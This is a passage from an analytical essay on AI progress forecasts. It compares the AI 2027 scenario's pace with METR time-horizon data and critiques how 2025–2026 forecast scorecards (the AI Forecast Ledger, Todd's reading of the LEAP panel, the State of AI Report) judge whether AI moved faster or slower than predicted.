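| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope, 1.63 | 1.48 | Level |
| Index, all developers, 1.4 | 1.31 | Behind |
| Low end of METR's range, 1.3 | 1.23 | Behind |

The scenario follows one leading company, which is a reason to prefer the figures for Anthropic alone. But any catching up by Anthropic appears in those figures as acceleration, so they probably overstate how fast the best available AI was improving.

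Later in November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) provided strong evidence the other way. It compared the scenario with new data on the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google, a gap of almost seven doublings. Part of the gap reflects a harder test, because real work is messier than the benchmark tasks on which METR bases its time horizons. Even so, the gap is evidence against treating a rise in benchmark scores as an equal rise in what AI can do inside a company.

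If everything else is at 80% of the scenario's pace and the research speed-up is at 126%, the speed-up needs a weight of about 43% to bring the combined multiplier to 1. Someone who thinks research automation will determine the later dates could defend that weight, but only if the speed-up is measured well enough. A speed-up of 1.2, which is within METR's range, would put this indicator behind the scenario too.

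The same rule should apply whichever way the indicator points. In February the authors cautioned against reading too much into the 17% because nobody could observe the speed-up directly. By November they had a better source, which they called the biggest influence on their new forecasts, though not the only one. Better evidence deserves more weight, but the public part of it doesn't justify ignoring the other indicators. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting.

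### From a pace to a date

In August the authors had used the multiplier to forecast when AI would automate coding. Their milestone was an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the scenario's pace, they wrote, it would arrive in mid-2027. If k is the multiplier, the calculation is

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/k

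where 2025.25 is the start of April 2025 and 2027 is the scenario's date for the milestone. With k = 0.75 the result is 2027.58, or the end of July 2027. With 0.60 it is early March 2028. The published range of 70–90% gives dates from March to October 2027, so the disputes over categories and dropped predictions move the answer by about seven months.

The formula assumes a constant ratio, which is a stronger assumption than it looks because the scenario itself speeds up as AI takes over research. For the ratio to hold, real progress would have to speed up in the same way, stretched over a longer period. The multiplier is also an average since April 2025, not the current speed. At a 75% pace, about 12 of the scenario's first 21 months had happened by mid-August 2026, after 16 real months, and the timing of the rest depends on later progress.

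| Pace after mid-August 2026 | Date of the coding milestone |
|---|---|
| Same as the scenario's | Early May 2027 |
| 87% | Mid-June 2027 |
| 75% | End of July 2027 |
| 50% | Late January 2028 |

Taking both gradings at face value (65% up to the end of 2025 and 75% up to August) gives a pace of 87% for the period between them. This is a poor estimate of the actual speed because the questions changed, but it shows that when the average rises, the recent pace is above the average.

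There are reasons to think the ratio could rise or fall. In a February calculation, a constant 65% would make the scenario's final year, from automated coding to superintelligence, last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030, which is equivalent to cutting the ratio from 65% to a little over 50%. The August calculation at 75% does not allow for this slower growth.

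Recent acceleration could instead raise the ratio, but only if it is greater than the acceleration already in the scenario. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress has accelerated further since.

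Averaging the pace multipliers before converting them to a date introduces another error. In February, valuations were at 44% of the scenario's pace and the average for revenue and valuations was 80%, so revenue was at 116%. At those paces, valuations would take 2.27 times as long as in the scenario and revenue 0.86 times as long. The average of those times is 1.57, which is equivalent to a pace of only 64%. Averaging paces always gives an earlier date than averaging times, unless the paces are all equal. If a milestone depends on several things, even the average time gives too early a date, because the milestone can't be reached until the slowest of them is in place.

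Kokotajlo gave the calculation little weight in August, moving his forecast only one month earlier because of it. The November update relied on other methods, including a model of how AI research feeds back on itself. Keeping only the simulations with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the forecast later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most of the simulations kept before.

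## Two scorecards for 2025 and 2026 with opposite verdicts

In autumn 2026 two reviews of AI forecasts reached opposite conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public list of predictions and verdicts, included five settled predictions by 4 September. Only one had come true, and the other four had overestimated AI. Seven weeks later Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He ranked superforecasters and the general public as the furthest off, followed by AI experts. He found that the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated AI, but only slightly.

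### How both can be right

| Prediction | Made by | Target year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning outperforms radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton | 2021 | Missed |
| AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | Hit |
| AI is smarter than any human | Elon Musk | 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman | 2025 | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei | 2025 | Missed |

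Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies: Musk (xAI), Altman (OpenAI) and Amodei (Anthropic). Todd mostly scores the median answers of a large panel. Progress in the same year can easily be slower than a chief executive promised and faster than a panel expected. Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and according to the Ledger they did not. But Todd reports that AI assisted more work by the end of that year than most of the panel had forecast.

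The olympiad gold medal shows the same thing with a single event. It is the Ledger's only hit, because Yudkowsky had bet it would happen, but it was a bad miss for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had given it a 2.3% chance.

The two reviews also treat lateness differently. Todd suggests that a reader who took company leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The other review lists hits and misses, so it would count something promised within six months that arrived after 12 as a miss.

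With only five predictions, one hit is compatible with a long-run hit rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Hinton's prediction was made in 2016 and due in 2021, so it has no bearing on progress in 2025 and 2026. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger scores the prediction by whether AI displaced radiologists, and their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is strong evidence against his advice, but much weaker evidence about how well the software reads scans.

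The list of predictions also changes. The AI Forecast Ledger's August issue had 12, but by September one about agents earning revenue was gone and two others had moved from "pending" to "on track". These changes didn't affect the hit rate, which counts only settled predictions. But the rate is based on just five predictions, so an editor who can add and remove entries as outcomes become clear has a lot of influence over it.

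### The panel behind Todd's comparison

Todd draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. He joined the panel that August. LEAP sends out five or six questions about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. Tetlock and Karger count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

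Forecasters see the rules for resolving each question, and usually a recent baseline, before they answer. They normally give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for quantities. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy and good reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

The experts are not a random sample. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. When the institute reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, its main results barely changed.

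The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP partly to find out which forecasters are most accurate, but it does not seem to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet. The scores it published in 2025 come from its 2022 tournament. For LEAP, it has commented on individual questions, so Todd's ranking is his own reading of the forecasts, not an institute score.

### Forecasts and results

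| Question | Due | Median forecasts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 1 January 2031 | Public 50%, experts 75%, Todd 97% | 94% (September 2026) |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | End of 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 33% or 53% (around the end of 2025) |
| METR's 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours (May 2026) |
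| Share of work assisted by AI | End of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion (July 2026) |

**FrontierMath** is the clearest case for Todd's verdict. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, and AI passed 90% more than four years before then.

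However, he gives the wrong date for his own forecast. He says he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January in 2026, 2028 and 2031, and the 32% is probably for the first of those dates. If so, it should be compared with the 40.7% reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and he missed by 9 points instead of 62. Progress was still faster than he predicted. The record was 29% when he joined the panel, so he expected a gain of about 3 points, and the actual gain was almost 12.

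**LiveCodeBench Pro** is a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert, surveyed in late 2025, expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The experts' forecast was too low, but the size of the miss is very uncertain. A commenter noted that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and each of the previous leaders had solved one. The experts' 14% equals about two problems, and Todd's figure of 53% for the end of 2025 equals eight. A system that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The problem set also changes over time, and the question counts the best result, which can inflate the score. A model that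 could solve a third of such problems would average about 46% on the best of four sets.

LEAP asked about METR's time-horizon measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the published record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Mythos preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions. It exceeded the public's median forecast but not the experts' or superforecasters' medians. Todd's remark in October that his own forecast of 6 hours seemed on track suggests that the record had since passed all three medians.

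**AI-assisted work.** The result of 5.7% looks faster than the forecast of 4%, but the baseline behind that forecast was later revised. Respondents saw a baseline of 2%, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double. A later version of the underlying paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If respondents had seen 4.1% and still expected use to double, they would have forecast 8.2%, and 5.7% would have been slower than predicted. In any case, the miss of 1.7 points was small compared with the standard deviation of the experts' combined distribution for 2025, which was 5.7 points.

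The superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low unless revenue falls before the end of the year. Todd forecast $225 billion for frontier AI companies, which he thinks may be too high. Revenue has also outpaced the AI 2027 scenario, although progress has otherwise been slower than the scenario described. Its leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

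Todd also notes that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. This matters a great deal, but it gets little attention in a review with his title.

### Why an unfinished year looks fast

When Todd wrote, the deadline had passed only for the question on AI-assisted work and, on the more likely reading of its date, his first FrontierMath forecast. The questions on LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue had two months left, and the later FrontierMath question had more than four years.

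A benchmark record can't fall, so once it passes the forecast, the result is certain to be faster than forecast, however long remains. A record still below the forecast might yet pass it, so nobody can call the result slow before the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute made the first point about LiveCodeBench Pro, noting that later problem sets might produce lower scores but the question would still resolve at 33% or more.

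A tally taken before the deadline can therefore contain fast results but no slow ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel forecasts ten records for the end of December. Five will end above the median forecast, and three of those, say, have passed it by late October.

| Position | Late October | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Above the forecast | 3 | 5 |
| Below the forecast for certain | 0 | 5 |
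| Undecided | 7 | 0 |

In October, three questions have come out fast and seven are undecided. A scorer who counts only the decided questions could report that the panel underestimated AI every time, but that would be as wrong as counting the undecided ones as slow. As with the unmet milestones in the 2016 survey, the scorer should compare the count with what the panel expected by the same date. If each record had a 30% chance of passing its forecast by late October, three out of ten means progress is on pace with the forecasts.

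LEAP did not collect those probabilities, but a scorer can draw a line from the baseline to the forecast. By 8 May, 7% of the time between the survey's opening and the end of the year had passed, and on a log scale the time-horizon record had already covered 89% of the gain that the median expert expected by December. That is far ahead of a steady path, so the unfinished year does not explain this result. But records move in jumps, and one model produced the entire gain. Anthropic released its preview in April, so some of the progress may have happened before respondents answered but not yet appeared on METR's chart.

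The FrontierMath result is even harder to dismiss, since the experts' forecast had more than four years left to run. The distortion mainly affects the claim about "almost everyone", because questions on which forecasters were too optimistic resolve last. A likely example is Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, which looks too high and was still unresolved in October.

Unlike records, revenue and the share of work assisted by AI can fall, so a total of $100 billion in July makes it very likely, but not certain, that the December figure will exceed $90 billion. Sceptical predictions have the opposite problem. The Ledger's open list includes the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. A breakthrough could prove him wrong at any time, but he can't be proved right for years. A sceptic's interim record therefore tends to look worse than the final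 one.

### Hit rates without direction

The State of AI Report (2026) has the longest record of this kind. Each annual edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following year's edition grades. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half.

Neither figure shows whether AI moved faster or slower than predicted, partly because the predictions don't include probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that all 69 predictions were about events that would mean fast progress, and that the writers gave each one the same probability.

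| Chance given to each event | Expected hits | Actual hits | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.7 | 33 | Faster |
| 48% | 33.1 | 33 | On pace |
| 70% | 48.3 | 33 | Slower |

According to the report, most of its predictions concern events with low base rates, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year. That makes a 48% hit rate more impressive, and would favour the first row if the writers also gave these events low probabilities. But people who publish ten predictions a year presumably choose ones they believe in, so the writers may have been much more confident than 30%.

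The other problem is that misses can point either way. The report discusses four of its own:

| Prediction | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Asian chipmakers becomes part of the US–China trade war (2018) | It did, by 2022 | Later than predicted |
| A group spends over $1 billion training one model (2023) | Events overtook the miss after the year was up | Later than predicted |
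| Investment in humanoid robots trails off | It did not | Faster than predicted |
| Apple leads a trend towards AI that runs on the device | Right trend, wrong company | None |

The report concludes that its misses are more about timing than direction, meaning that the predicted events often happened later. But a late event counts as slower than predicted, so the first two rows both miss in the slow direction. The first row is about trade policy, however, so a scorer interested in AI capabilities would probably leave it out.

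Sorting the predictions by subject still doesn't show whether progress was faster or slower than predicted. In a July 2026 analysis, predictions about industry scored 75% and those about investment 38%, with half credit for partial results. The investment misses could include both acquisitions that never happened, which suggest slower progress, and funding that continued when the writers expected it to fall, which suggests faster progress.

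Counting a prediction as a hit can also hide whether progress was faster or slower than expected. If forecasters predict that a model will score above 50% on some test and one scores 95%, the prediction counts as a hit, although they may have greatly underestimated progress. A partial result can mean that the predicted event happened but was larger or smaller than predicted.

To tell whether progress was faster or slower than predicted, someone would have to go back through all 69 predictions and add four things: whether a Yes meant faster or slower progress, how far the outcome fell from the stated threshold, when, if ever, a missed event happened, and how likely the writers thought each prediction was to come true. The first three can still be found from public information. The probabilities are lost unless the writers noted them at the time, and estimating them now would risk hindsight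 bias. Even without them, the dates and distances would show whether the typical miss was late or early, which is much better evidence of pace than the 48% figure.

### Questions set in advance and claims picked for prominence

A list of famous predictions will usually make progress look slow, even if forecasters as a group are unbiased. Suppose 100 people guess the year of some milestone, their guesses average 2030 with a standard deviation of two years, and the milestone arrives in 2030. If the press reports only the five earliest guesses, these will average about 2026 and all be wrong. AI would seem four years behind to anyone reading only that list, even though the group's average was exactly right and nobody was dishonest.

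The Ledger's rule of logging the loudest predictions is a good way to hold prominent people to account, since their claims influence investors and governments more than a panel's median forecast does. But those predictions are a poor guide to what people in general expected.

LEAP avoids the problem by asking everyone the same questions and publishing the rules first, but this does not make the questions neutral. Both benchmarks that Todd uses were chosen for being hard, so scores started low and had a lot of room to rise. The earlier Metaculus tournament had also found faster progress on benchmarks than on other subjects. By May 2026 LEAP had run at least eight surveys with a total of 40 or more questions, on subjects including how many junior staff technology companies hire and what share of drug sales will come from AI-discovered drugs. Many of the questions are due to resolve in 2030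 or 2040. Todd discusses only a handful, and a selection made in October 2026 will naturally favour questions with striking news.

People can also misunderstand a question asked in advance. One LEAP item asks what share of the panel will describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid in 2030, but it reads as if it asks how likely each outcome is. According to titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, respondents probably misread it. A person could be almost certain of moderate progress and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed how it describes the results, but maintains that its main findings are unaffected. The public looks more bullish than the experts on this question, with an average of 26% for rapid progress against 23%, but because of the probable misreading, this should not count for much in a ranking of the two groups.

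### Whether the ranking of groups holds up

A ranking of forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions at about the same time. The public, superforecasters and experts on LEAP did so, and the order of their medians differs across six questions.

| Question | Asked | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 2025 | 12% | 8% | 20% |
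| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2040 | 2025 | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| Capacity of very large data centres, 2030 | Late 2025 | 83 GW | 86 GW | 92 GW |
| Three firms with at most five staff each worth $10 billion | Late 2025 | 2031 | 2033 | 2032 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | Spring 2026 | 2037 | 2028 | 2030 |

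Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on three of the six questions and slower progress on the other three. The institute chose to highlight these questions, so they are not a fair sample. Tetlock and Karger report that, across all forecasts with a clear direction in the first three surveys, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69%, while superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

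Forecasts that are statistically "indistinguishable" may still differ. With 60 superforecasters and at most 339 experts, a test would more often than not miss a real gap smaller than about a quarter of the typical spread among individuals. Where the differences were detectable, superforecasters were the more cautious group far more often (26% to 4%), which is good evidence that they were somewhat more cautious overall in 2025. Since AI then beat the experts' forecasts on several benchmarks, the superforecasters were probably further off. This part of Todd's ranking holds, and it agrees with the 2022 tournament.

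It may already be out of date. In spring 2026 the superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than experts for time horizons and slightly earlier ones for artificial general intelligence. Their median date for its arrival, if it arrives this century, was 2047, against 2050 for experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, on a scale up to 10. Superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, though superforecasters still expected a slightly smaller impact, at 7.89 against 8.06. Todd describes a similar change in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he corrected this by the end of the year.

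The evidence for placing company leaders at the top of the ranking is much weaker. They did not answer the panel's questions as a group, and their best-known predictions are about different, vaguer outcomes. Tetlock and Karger cite forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, most of which can't be settled yet. The Ledger's three settled claims from company heads were all misses, and they were chosen because they were prominent. A group median from hundreds of people should not appear on the same scale as a few remarks by three executives.

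Working at an AI company doesn't seem to make people more bullish either. LEAP's 76 industry experts include 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between LEAP's four kinds of expert (7.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. If the leaders do expect faster progress than everyone else, the reason may be what they know, what they are selling or which of their remarks people repeat.

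Todd's judgement that the leaders were only a little too optimistic also depends on whether the error is measured in years or as a ratio. Something promised in six months that takes 18 is only a year late, but it takes three times as long as promised. On FrontierMath, the median expert expected AI to take about five and a half years to score 75%, and it passed that score in 14 months at most. That is an error of more than four years, or a factor of at least 4.5. The leaders' worst case under Todd's rule is still smaller than the experts' error on this question when both are measured as ratios, but the difference is much less than it is in years.
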